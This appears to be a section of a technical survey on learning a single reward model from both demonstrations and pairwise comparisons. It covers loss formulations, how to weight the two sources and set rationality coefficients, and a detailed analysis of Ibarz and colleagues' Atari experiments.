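This changes the model of the demonstrator. $1/\lambda$ replaces $\beta_D$, and responses that are more probable under the reference model get more weight. The reward therefore only has to account for how the demonstrations differ from the reference model's output. If an SFT model already produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best fit to the demonstrations is a flat reward, while the comparisons still imply a gap of 1.39 between B and C. Zeng and colleagues point out that choosing between two responses under this model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula only when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is uniform.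 Combining this demonstrator model with plain Bradley-Terry for raters adds the assumption, which seems reasonable, that writing habits influence demonstrators but not raters.

Li, Li and colleagues estimate that training both models takes roughly as long as two SFT runs plus the time to generate responses for every training prompt, and the reward model also has to fit in memory. In their experiments with a separate reward model, they saved time by sampling from the policy once, training the reward model on the whole dataset, and then training the policy. This still beat SFT for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but after one round the samples no longer come from the policy that the theory requires.

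#### Replacing it with demonstration contrasts

A simpler approach pairs each demonstration with a sample $\xi'$ from the policy, labels the demonstration as better, and maximises $\log \sigma(r_\theta(\xi_D) - r_\theta(\xi'))$. This objective has the same form as the comparison loss, so the same code can handle both kinds of data. Zeng and colleagues use it in their algorithms for language models, including AIHF, which learns from both demonstrations and comparisons.

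Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, use a variant in their method LEOPARD. It models each demonstration as a choice from a set containing that demonstration and the agent's stored behaviours, so the sum covers only trajectories the learner already has. Every demonstration has to outscore the agent separately. Brown et al. warn that if the loss required only one demonstration to outscore the agent, an excellent demonstration could satisfy it alone, and a merely good one could end up below the agent's poor behaviour.

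They also prove that if the total loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the reward puts every labelled pair in the right order. Noisy raters make this guarantee hard to use. In the example, no reward can agree with both the eight raters who preferred B and the two who preferred C, so the ten comparisons alone have a loss of at least 5.0.

Contrasts also estimate something different from the original likelihood. With plenty of data, the logistic loss is lowest when the reward equals

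$$\log \frac{p(\xi)}{q(\xi)}$$

plus a constant, where $p$ is the demonstrators' distribution and $q$ the policy's. If the policy picks among A, B and C at random, this gives the familiar B–C gap of 1.10. If the policy already matches the demonstrators, the gap is zero. The label "demonstration is better" has become false about as often as it is true, and mixing such pairs into the joint objective dilutes the raters' 1.39. This makes contrasts most useful early in training, while the policy is clearly worse than the demonstrators.

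#### Training an adversarial classifier

It is possible to keep the convenience of telling demonstrations from samples and still recover the right reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, train a classifier on an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. The policy trains against it, trying to produce behaviour that the classifier mistakes for a demonstration. With $\beta_D = 1$, the classifier's probability that $\xi$ is a demonstration is

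$$D(\xi) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(\xi) - \log Z - \log q(\xi)\big).$$

Here $\log Z$ is a number that the classifier learns. The best possible classifier outputs $p(\xi)/(p(\xi) + q(\xi))$, which requires $r_\theta(\xi) - \log Z = \log p(\xi)$, so the reward does not depend on the policy's probability. In the example, when the policy matches the demonstrators, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every response, but the learned rewards still have a B–C gap of 1.10. The paper proves that the best value of $Z$ is the sampling estimate from guided cost learning, and that the two methods have identical gradients for the reward. For language models, $Z$ varies by prompt, but a reward network can absorb it into the reward's free constant.

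The joint objective then adds the comparison loss on the same $r_\theta$. Adversarial imitation learning with preferences likewise combines a demonstration-matching classifier with preference learning. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapts this method to simulated traffic.

The correction requires the exact probability $q(\xi)$, which language models provide but many other policies don't. Without the correction, an ordinary classifier learns the flat reward again. When there are few demonstrations, both classifiers and contrasts can also separate them from the policy's samples by superficial features. If every demonstration ends with a full stop and the policy's samples often don't, the model can rely on punctuation and learn very little about quality. Comparisons between two policy samples help because raters can prefer the response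 with the worse punctuation.

### Why a plain difference of rewards runs away

The demonstration gradient raises the demonstration's reward and lowers the rewards of the policy's samples. Maximising the plain difference $r(y) - r(y')$ between a demonstration $y$ and a stored sample $y'$ also does this, but if each response has a separate reward, the gap grows without limit. The slope is always $+1$ for the demonstration and $-1$ for the sample, however far apart their rewards already are. With a step size of 0.1, the gap grows by 0.2 per step, so starting from zero it reaches 200 after 1,000 steps.

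The full likelihood has the same gradient at any given moment, but the samples change. As a demonstration's reward rises, an up-to-date policy produces it more often, so more of the gradient's downward pressure on sampled rewards applies to the demonstration itself. This feedback, which stored samples can't provide, stops A's reward from rising in the example once the policy produces A 60% of the time.

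The logistic loss provides a substitute. The slope of $\log \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$ is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. With the same step size, the gap is about 5.3 after 1,000 steps and 7.6 after 10,000. If all the labels agree, the gap keeps growing, but the loss can't fall below zero. If some labels disagree, as they do for B and C, a finite gap minimizes the loss.

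Zeng and colleagues replace the plain difference with the log-sigmoid for this reason. The effect also matters for deciding when to stop training. Brown, Ek and Mullins compared LEOPARD with an IRL method whose loss had no lower bound, so they had to fix that method's training length in advance and try several values. They could stop training LEOPARD once its loss had changed by less than 10% for three steps in a row.

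Another solution is to limit the reward. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, only one of which is demonstrated. SFT moves all the probability onto that response. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, that response instead gets a probability of $e^{R/\lambda}/(2 + e^{R/\lambda})$, which is 0.79 when $R/\lambda = 2$. Even the exact likelihood needs a limit like this here, because without one the best fit has an infinite reward gap.

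Brown, Ek and Mullins note that demonstrations are usually very different from the agent's behaviour, so the reward model separates them easily. Once it does, the contrasts saturate and provide almost no gradient, so the model learns nothing finer from the demonstrations. New samples from a better policy restore some of the gradient because they are harder to distinguish from the demonstrations.

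### The steps in order

The procedure below uses contrasts, the easiest version to implement for a language model. The version with the sampled normaliser replaces the line for `demo` with the average of $\beta_D\, r(x, y) - \log \hat{Z}(x)$ and includes the demonstrations among the samples. Multiplying each batch average by the size of its dataset keeps the objective a sum over all the data. Without those factors, 100 demonstrations would have as much total influence as 10,000 comparisons.

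```
Inputs:  demonstrations (x, y), N_D of them
         comparisons (x, y_plus, y_minus), N_C of them
         reference policy pi_ref, reward model r
         coefficients beta_D and beta_C, drift penalty lambda

pi = pi_ref

repeat for each round:

    # 1. Collect alternatives to the demonstrations
    for each demonstration prompt x:
        sample a response y_prime from pi

    # 2. Fit one reward to both sources
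    repeat until the loss levels off:
        draw a batch of demonstrations with their samples
        draw a batch of comparisons
        demo = average of log sigmoid(beta_D * (r(x, y) - r(x, y_prime)))
        comp = average of log sigmoid(beta_C * (r(x, y_plus) - r(x, y_minus)))
        loss = -(N_D * demo + N_C * comp) / (N_D + N_C)
        update r to reduce loss

    # 3. Improve the policy on the new reward
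    update pi to increase
        average of r(x, y_prime) - lambda * log(pi(y_prime|x) / pi_ref(y_prime|x))
        over fresh samples y_prime from pi

    # 4. Check on data that played no part in training
    measure how often r agrees with held-out comparisons
    stop if agreement has stopped improving

return r and pi
```

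## Setting the weight between the two sources

If a programmer leaves the dataset sizes out of the procedure above, training still produces a reward model, but a different one, because the relative influence of the two sources changes. Any loss that includes both kinds of data implies a relative weight between them, even if nobody chose it.

### Source weight, rationality and averaging

With its controls written out, the joint objective is

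$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = w \sum_{i=1}^{N_D} \big[\beta_D\, r_\theta(\xi_i) - \log Z_\theta\big] + \sum_{j=1}^{N_C} \log \sigma\big(\beta_C\,[r_\theta(\xi_j^+) - r_\theta(\xi_j^-)]\big).$$

The source weight $w$ multiplies the demonstrations' entire contribution to the objective. Setting $w = 2$ has the same effect as including every demonstration twice, without changing the model of the demonstrator. The coefficients $\beta_D$ and $\beta_C$ represent assumptions about how reliable people are. $\beta_D$ also appears inside $Z_\theta$, so changing it changes which reward fits the demonstrations best.

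A team can set the balance by accident when it chooses whether to sum or average the losses. Averaging each loss over its own dataset is equivalent to summing both with $w = N_C/N_D$. Suppose the team in the three-response example collects 1,000 comparisons of B with C instead of ten, and 80% still favour B. If it sums the losses, the B–C gap moves from 1.30 to 1.385, almost the 1.386 that the comparisons alone would give. If it averages them, the gap stays at 1.30, and the extra 990 judgments have no effect. Drawing half of every batch from each source has the same effect as averaging.

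With data like InstructGPT's, the distortion would be large. Its rankings imply between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses labelers ranked at a time. Averaging would therefore give each demonstration as much influence as 15 to 91 comparisons.

Summing isn't always right either, because it treats every item as independent evidence. The pairs implied by one ranking aren't independent, and neither are demonstrations by a few contractors with similar habits. Both kinds of dependence are reasons to move $w$ away from 1.

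Researchers have used both $w$ and $\beta$ to adjust for unreliable annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring how consistently each annotator answers over time and under different framings, then multiplying that annotator's whole loss by the score. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability from annotators' disagreements and also uses it as a training weight. Both weights act as a $w$ for each annotator. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead puts the annotator's commitment inside the Bradley-Terry formula as a $\beta$, where 0 means random answers and 1 means full commitment.

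### Halving each control

In the running example, six of ten demonstrators wrote A, three wrote B and one wrote C, and eight of ten raters preferred B to C. If the demonstrations have weight $w$, the counts behind the gap between B and C become $8 + 3w$ for B and $2 + w$ for C. Halving $w$ from 1 to 0.5 gives counts of 9.5 and 2.5 and a gap of 1.34, slightly closer to the 1.39 that comparisons give alone. For any $w$, the gap stays between 1.10, the value from demonstrations alone, and 1.39.

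Halving $\beta_D$ can. Writing $g$ for the B–C gap and keeping $\beta_C = 1$, the best fit satisfies

$$\beta_D\,\big[3 - 4\,\sigma(\beta_D\, g)\big] + \big[8 - 10\,\sigma(g)\big] = 0.$$

At $\beta_D = 0.5$ the solution is 1.48, which is above the comparison-only value of 1.39. If the demonstrators are that noisy, it takes a larger reward gap to explain why they chose B over C three times to one, so the demonstrations alone now imply a gap of $\ln 3 / 0.5 = 2.20$. The joint solution stays much closer to 1.39 because noisier choices also have less influence on the fit.

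| Change | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|
| None ($w = \beta_D = \beta_C = 1$) | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Halve $w$ | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| Halve $\beta_D$ | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Halve $\beta_C$ | 0.56 | 1.81 |
| Halve both $\beta_D$ and $\beta_C$ | 1.29 | 2.60 |

The two controls differ more in the A–B column, where halving $w$ barely changes the gap but halving $\beta_D$ more than doubles it. No rater saw A, so only the demonstrators provide evidence about how much better it is than B, and $\beta_D$ sets the scale of that evidence. If the team halves $\beta_D$ and then trains a policy with a drift penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the policy will favour A over B by an extra factor of 2.6. A team that lowers $\beta_D$ to reduce the influence of demonstrators it distrusts may therefore exaggerate the reward of whatever only those demonstrators covered.

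If the reward can take any scale, only the ratio $\beta_D/\beta_C$ matters, because halving both coefficients just doubles every difference in the learned reward. If weight decay, a bounded output or a fixed-length weight vector restricts the scale, the absolute values matter too.

In the unnormalised linear model, by contrast, a demonstration contributes $w\,\beta_D\,\omega \cdot \Phi(\xi_D)$, so $w$ and $\beta_D$ appear only as a product, and lowering $\beta_D$ shrinks the demonstrations' influence. If each response has its own weight and the weight vector has length at most 1, the joint fit gives a B–C gap of 0.65 at $\beta_D = 1$ and 0.80 at $\beta_D = 0.5$. As $\beta_D$ falls towards zero, the gap rises towards 1.39 but never passes it. DemPref's $\beta_D$ of 0.02 is therefore best understood as a small source weight, not as a sign that the demonstrators acted almost at random. Maximum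 likelihood can't estimate $\beta_D$ in this model either, because without a normaliser the score of any demonstration with positive $\omega \cdot \Phi$ keeps rising as $\beta_D$ rises.

### The cost of a wrong β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much a learner loses by assuming the wrong $\beta$. Their main environment was a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours and a goal in one corner, and the unknown reward gave each colour a value. They considered 1,000 candidate reward vectors, few enough to compute the exact probability of each given the feedback. They scaled every vector to length 1, so the learner couldn't compensate for a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling the reward.

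To calibrate $\beta$, they had a simulated person give feedback five times on each of four random rewards that the learner knew. They then chose the $\beta$ that made this feedback most probable. With these 20 answers per feedback type, the mean error in $\beta$ was about 0.05 for demonstrations and 0.06 for comparisons. The learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. They scored the learner by regret, which is 0 if pursuing the inferred reward works as well as pursuing the true one, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random.

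With the fitted $\beta$, the learner did about as well as one given the true value. A learner with $\beta$ fixed at 1 did considerably worse when the person was noisier than this value implies, but not much worse when the person was more careful.

Three propositions in the paper are meant to explain this asymmetry. One is that a higher assumed $\beta$ concentrates the learner's belief on fewer rewards, which makes it more confident whether or not the person is reliable enough to justify that. Another is that if a person picks an option that falls short of the best one by $\Delta$ under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most $e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the assumed value. Suppose B is truly better than C by 1.39 and a rater with $\beta = 1$ prefers C, which happens one time in five. A learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ gives this choice a probability of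 about one in a million under the true reward, so a single mistake practically rules that reward out.

The proposition about careful people is too strong as stated. According to it, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any $\beta$ the learner assumes, as long as the person always chooses optimally. But if a rater always picks B over C, a larger reward gap between them makes those choices more likely under any positive finite $\beta$, so a reward that exaggerates the gap fits better than the true one. A weaker claim is enough for the argument. Under the true reward, the best of $n$ options always has a probability of at least $1/n$, so a correct choice can't lower the true reward's likelihood nearly as much as a mistake can.

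Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a lower $\beta$ when its value is uncertain. This advice depends on the reward scale being fixed. In a joint objective with an unrestricted reward, lowering $\beta_D$ as a precaution is equivalent to raising $\beta_C$, which makes the learner overconfident in the raters. A team that wants to be cautious about both sources has to limit the scale of the reward and lower both coefficients.

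#### Which source is more informative

The value of $\beta$ also affects which kind of data is worth collecting. The team let the learner choose its own queries by expected information gain, or how much the answer should narrow down the reward. When people were equally rational in every kind of feedback, demonstrations were more informative at high $\beta$ and comparisons at low $\beta$. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can offer two options whose difference depends strongly on the reward. With comparisons, however, the learner may ask about the wrong aspect of the reward. In a toy model where only one of $N$ aspects matters, a given pair has a $1/N$ chance of testing the right one.

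People may also be much better at one task than the other. In one simulation, $\beta$ was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, while the default learner assumed 1 for both. The learner uses $\beta$ both to choose a query and to interpret the answer. Here the correct values were particularly important for choosing, because they led the learner to choose comparisons, and interpreting those with $\beta = 1$ only underestimated the rater. In another simulation, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations and 0.5 for comparisons. Interpretation mattered more in this case, because the default learner still mostly chose demonstrations, which were the better source, but gave them far too much weight.

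*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found less sensitivity to errors in the raters' coefficients. Its method for choosing questions and raters remained stable when random errors inflated those coefficients by up to 3. The errors came from the same range for every rater, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' default was ten times too high for one source and ten times too low for the other.

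#### Real people and systematic errors

In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The team made demonstrating hard by having the grid advance six steps a second and the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. To test each reward, the team fitted $\beta$ on the other four.

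Fitting $\beta$ reduced regret compared with assuming $\beta = 1$ when the learner used demonstrations ($p = 0.02$), and especially when it could choose between the two kinds of feedback ($p = 0.0001$). It made no significant difference for comparisons ($p = 0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they aren't independent and the $p$-values probably overstate the certainty. The large gap between the two sources was also part of the study's design, so the results can't show how often such gaps arise in practice.

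People also make systematic errors, which the Boltzmann model doesn't represent. Fitting $\beta$ still helped with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moments. When a demonstrator had both biases, fitting $\beta$ lowered regret from 0.37 to 0.11. A learner with an exact model of the biases had a regret of 0.05.

Fitting $\beta$ did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The $\beta$ that best described an optimist under one reward often didn't suit another. With strong optimism, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally badly, and changing $\beta$ couldn't identify the right one. Comparisons may avoid this bias, because someone who misjudges what will happen can still judge a run that has already finished.

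### Estimating β for language models

Calibrating on known rewards is difficult with text. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes one can "incept" a reward into a person's head, and there is no agreed formula for the quality of a summary. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate noise from ordinary preference data, but they can learn only a limited amount this way because the reward's scale is not fixed.

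If a rater picks the better of two items with probability $P$, the log-odds $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ equal $\beta$ times the reward gap, so one rater's answers about one pair can't separate the two. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) points out that if several raters judge the same pair, the gap is common to them and the ratios of their coefficients follow. A rater who is right 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, and one who is right 75% of the time has 1.10, so the second has half the $\beta$ of the first. (This also gives a feel for the units: *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same percentages to illustrate a doubling of noise.)

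The same calculation works across sources if demonstrators and raters cover some of the same responses. In the three-response example, the log-odds of B over C are 1.10 among demonstrators and 1.39 among raters, so the estimate of $\beta_D/\beta_C$ is 0.79. With that ratio, a single reward fits both datasets exactly. But only four demonstrators wrote B or C, and the estimate would have been zero if one of the three who wrote B had written C instead. A low ratio may also mean that demonstrators and raters want different things, which no choice of $\beta$ can fix.

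Transport economists have long dealt with a similar problem when combining records of real trips with survey choices between hypothetical ones. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) follows a 1990 method by Ben-Akiva and Morikawa. The method assumes the same tastes in both datasets, fixes the scale at 1 for the real trips and estimates the scale for the hypothetical ones jointly with the other parameters. The equivalent in reward learning is to fix one of the two coefficients and fit the other jointly with the reward.

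More flexible noise models require more information to identify. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ between responses and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the common scale of reward and noise. Adding judgments of whether a response clears each of two fixed quality thresholds is enough to determine it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) fits the reward and the raters' rationality together on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries rating language-model responses. Rationality is modelled as a weighted sum of personal characteristics, with one weight fixed in advance because otherwise scaling the reward up and rationality down would fit the data equally well. Being aged 55 to 64 raised the rationality estimate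 by 0.28 relative to the baseline group and being somewhat familiar with language models raised it by 0.20, while fluent English added only 0.01. A high estimate means that a group's choices follow the shared reward closely, so careful people with unusual tastes would also appear irrational.

Group averages may reveal little about individuals. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied how PRISM participants use the 0–100 rating scale and tested six characteristics, including age, education and English fluency. Only gender's effect on a person's baseline score remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Even one $\beta$ per person can be too coarse, because the same annotator may be reliable on some types of prompt but not others (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

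Most of this work is about raters. Estimating $\beta_D$ for people who write responses is harder, particularly with demonstration contrasts. If the reward model can easily distinguish human writing from the policy's samples, the likelihood favours a very high $\beta_D$ even if the writers were careless, so the estimate measures how recognisable the demonstrations are.

### Choosing the values

A team that can calibrate could write a scoring rubric for some prompts, for instance one point per key fact and minus two per error, and ask its writers and raters to follow it. Everyone else has to sweep over values and check them on held-out data. One workable order is:

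1. Split both datasets by prompt and hold out part of each. Splitting by item instead would let responses to the same prompt appear on both sides.
2. Sum the losses, with $w = 1$ and $\beta_C = 1$. If the reward is unrestricted, $\beta_D$ now sets the only ratio that matters.
3. Use the calibrated $\beta_D$ if there is one. Otherwise train a reward model at each of several values, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
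4. Record the held-out log-likelihood of each source separately, and choose the $\beta_D$ with the highest total. With contrasts, pair the held-out demonstrations with the same stored samples every time.
5. Vary $w$ only after that, and judge it by held-out comparisons alone. Include some comparisons between outputs of the newly trained policy.

Log-likelihood is a better criterion than accuracy here because accuracy ignores scale. Raj fitted a separate scale and offset for each PRISM participant, which left pairwise accuracy unchanged at 68.34% but improved held-out log-likelihood by 5.7%. Most of the gain came from a minority of participants.

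The weighted loss can't be used to choose $w$, because setting $w = 0$ removes the demonstrations' share of the loss, so the total is always lowest there. Held-out comparisons avoid this problem, but if they come from the same old policy as the training pairs, they can't show whether the demonstrations taught the reward model about responses better than that policy's. Step 5 therefore needs fresh outputs.

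A source may be worth keeping even if a sweep favours a low weight for it. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of language models and reward models acting as judges on four benchmarks with known answers. On RewardBench 2, calibrating all 174 judges gave a log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the five most accurate. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, once its verdicts are reversed. Human preferences usually lack an answer key, so it will be harder in reward learning to identify which judges to reverse.

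Some teams instead train a separate reward model on each source and weight the outputs. Metz and colleagues did this for six kinds of simulated feedback, using either a plain average or weights that favoured models with less uncertain predictions. The combination matched the best single source on one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, but was average or worse on another, Walker2d. A plain average also weights the models implicitly, since a model whose outputs vary more has more influence.

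*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) automates the sweep by learning a weight for every training example. The method starts with equal weights, trains a reward model for a while, computes how the loss on a small trusted target set would change if each example counted slightly more, and adjusts the weights accordingly. On 155,577 human comparisons, with science, mathematics and coding preferences as the target, this reduced the test loss by 15% compared with equal weights. In mixtures of human labels and labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the learned weights beat both the human data alone and the unweighted mixture. The experiments used only comparisons, but the method needs only a loss for each example, so it could in principle weight demonstrations too. The target sets contained 3,000 and 6,796 examples, far more than a sweep over one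 or two numbers would need.

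## Combining the sources in Atari games

In the Atari experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in November 2018, demonstrations mainly trained the policy and comparisons trained the reward model. The experiments did not use a joint likelihood. Li and colleagues credit the team as the first to combine expert demonstrations with trajectory comparisons. The system is now outdated, with a reward model of four small convolutional layers, and Brown and colleagues, who developed LEOPARD, report that fitting one reward to both sources works better than the older method of using demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. But because the agents never saw the true score, the team could use that score to measure how much each source had helped.

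The team wanted demonstrations for coverage, and because a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

### The training procedure

The policy learns by DQfD, a method that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had developed for games with a known score. A neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays well from then on. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. In states from the demonstrations, DQfD adds the loss

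$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s, a_E),$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's action and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other. The loss only reaches zero when the expert's action beats all the others by at least the margin. Without it, the network could assign absurdly high values to actions that the expert never tried, because no data would contradict them.

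Ibarz and colleagues replaced the known score with a learned reward, and trained as follows:

1. Train the policy on the demonstrations alone for 20,000 batches.
2. Let this policy play, and cut random clips of 25 steps from its games. An annotator compares 500 pairs and marks one clip as better or the two as equal.
3. Fit the reward model to these judgments with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Train the policy on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches. Parts of the DQfD loss need a reward for each demonstrated step, which the reward model can now supply.
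5. Let the policy play for 100,000 steps while it trains on the predicted reward, with the demonstration loss still on. The annotator then compares some new clips, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. Repeat this step 500 times.

The rate of new comparisons halves after 5 million training steps and ends at about an eleventh of its starting value.

The demonstrations strongly influence the policy throughout step 5. The agent's memory holds a million steps of its own play and overwrites the oldest, but it never deletes a demonstration. The demonstration loss has a weight of 1 and a margin of 1, and that margin is large in the units of the learned reward. The reward's standard deviation is fixed at 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, so an action would have to earn an extra standard deviation of reward at each of the next 22 steps or so to be worth 1 more than another.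 Few single moves in a game matter that much, so the loss inflates the value of the expert's action in the states the expert visited.

### How demonstrations reach the reward model

In the basic version, the reward model's loss doesn't include demonstrations. They affect the reward model only indirectly, because a policy that imitates an expert produces different clips for the annotator to compare. Ibarz and colleagues write in their abstract that they used both sources to train the reward model, but they did so only in a variant with what they call automatic labels.

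In that variant, the team paired each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. These demonstration contrasts took no human time. They made up two thirds of the reward model's data at the start and about 13% after all 6,800 comparisons. All of them used clips from the early policy, which was usually much worse than the expert, so the team avoided labelling the expert as better than an agent that had already overtaken the expert.

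### Nine games and four setups

Six of the games came from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent that explores at random rarely scores in them. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game for Hester and colleagues.

The team compared imitation alone, comparisons alone, both sources, and both sources with automatic labels. They tested every setup that used comparisons with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. Each experiment lasted 50 million steps and had three runs. In most cases the annotator was the score-reading program. The agent got no signal when a game ended.

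A person would take about nine hours to make 6,800 comparisons, at the team's estimate of 750 an hour. The recorded demonstrations are much shorter, ranging from 12 minutes of play for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q*bert.

### Results by game

The table gives average scores. Each setup that used comparisons had 6,800 simulated ones. The imitation scores are from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings but a different imitation loss, so these scores are only a rough guide. The last column shows DQfD trained on the true score.

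| Game | Expert | Imitation alone | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
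| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Comparisons alone achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are so rare in these games that in many pairs neither clip contains any. The program marks such pairs as equal, which gives the reward model no information about how to score. A policy that starts by imitating the expert reaches places where there are points to compare. Demonstrations also helped a lot in Hero and in Q*bert, where 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. In *MAVRL* (2026), a more recent method for learning from several kinds of feedback, demonstrations also did especially well in tasks with sparse rewards, and combining all the kinds of feedback gave the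 strongest results overall.

A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues asked whether people's time would be better spent on extra demonstrations than on comparisons. The team didn't run that experiment, but these results suggest that more demonstrations by the same expert would have added little.

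In the other five games, demonstrations were of little use or harmful. The team concluded that the combination "outperforms using either in isolation", which fairly describes the average but not every game. Six games have a score both for comparisons alone and for the combination with automatic labels. The combination was ahead in two, level in one and behind in three, although three runs per setup are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller gaps. The case for combining is stronger when human time is short. The team estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the worst game had a better normalised score than the median game with 6,800 comparisons alone.

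The paper's best-known result is superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, meaning that the agent did better than the game tester's best recording. Comparisons alone did equally well in Pong and better in Enduro, so this result isn't evidence for combining the sources. It does show that the agent can do better than its demonstrations, which imitation alone didn't achieve in any of the nine games.

#### Seven games or eight

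The paper gives two counts of the games in which the combination beat imitation. The abstract gives seven, but the results section lists a win in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. The counts probably refer to different amounts of data, since the discussion section gives seven for runs with about 1,000 comparisons. In six games, the combination won under every condition.

In Private Eye, the result depends on the variant of the method. In the basic version, the policy imitated the demonstrations well at first, but training on comparisons made it much worse. With automatic labels and all 6,800 comparisons, the agent scored 52,000, compared with the 43,048 that Hester and colleagues got from imitation. The best version of the method therefore probably beat imitation in all nine games.

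#### Why demonstrations hurt in Enduro

In the racing game Enduro, the expert's best score was 803. Agents trained on comparisons alone scored about twice that, and adding demonstrations lowered the score to 1,200. More comparisons improved the agent only if it had no demonstrations. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, concluded that demonstrations override comparisons when the two conflict. He was surprised that the team had given priority to demonstrations, since people are probably worse at providing them than comparisons.

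The likely cause is the demonstration loss on the policy rather than the reward model. Hester and colleagues trained agents on Enduro's true score, without a reward model, and agents with demonstrations still scored slightly lower than agents without them (1,930 against 2,200). When Ibarz and colleagues phased the loss out during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations. A weak expert doesn't always do harm. In Pong, the expert lost by eight points on average, but the agent that learned from those games won by 19.

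#### Automatic labels

Automatic labels improved the scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, made no significant difference in most other games, and lowered the score in Breakout. The expert never used the best strategy in Breakout, which is to open a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and breaks many bricks in a row.

The harm is a little surprising, because the labels only rank the expert above an early imitator, and in Breakout the expert was better by a wide margin. But the expert needn't be better in every pair of clips, since a good player can easily go 1.7 seconds without scoring. The reward model may also have learned to give higher rewards to screens that resemble the expert's, which would lower the reward for a screen with a tunnel. The team also had the annotator compare pairs of demonstration clips, and found no change in performance.

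#### What held the scores down

The last column of the table helps separate a bad reward model from a bad learner. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the true score reached only 4,640, against the expert's 33,220, so a perfect reward model wouldn't have closed most of the gap. In Seaquest, the agent reached 12,400 with the true score but only 500 with the learned reward. The player commands a submarine that has to surface, and the agent with the learned reward never learned to do so. This was partly because the setup hid the ends of games, so the agent received only a small penalty when a game ended and gained more than that by staying down to shoot enemies.

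The program's comparisons also show only which clip scored more, not by how much. The reward model can learn the size of the difference between two rewards only from other pairs that happen to link them. In Seaquest, it didn't learn how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting.

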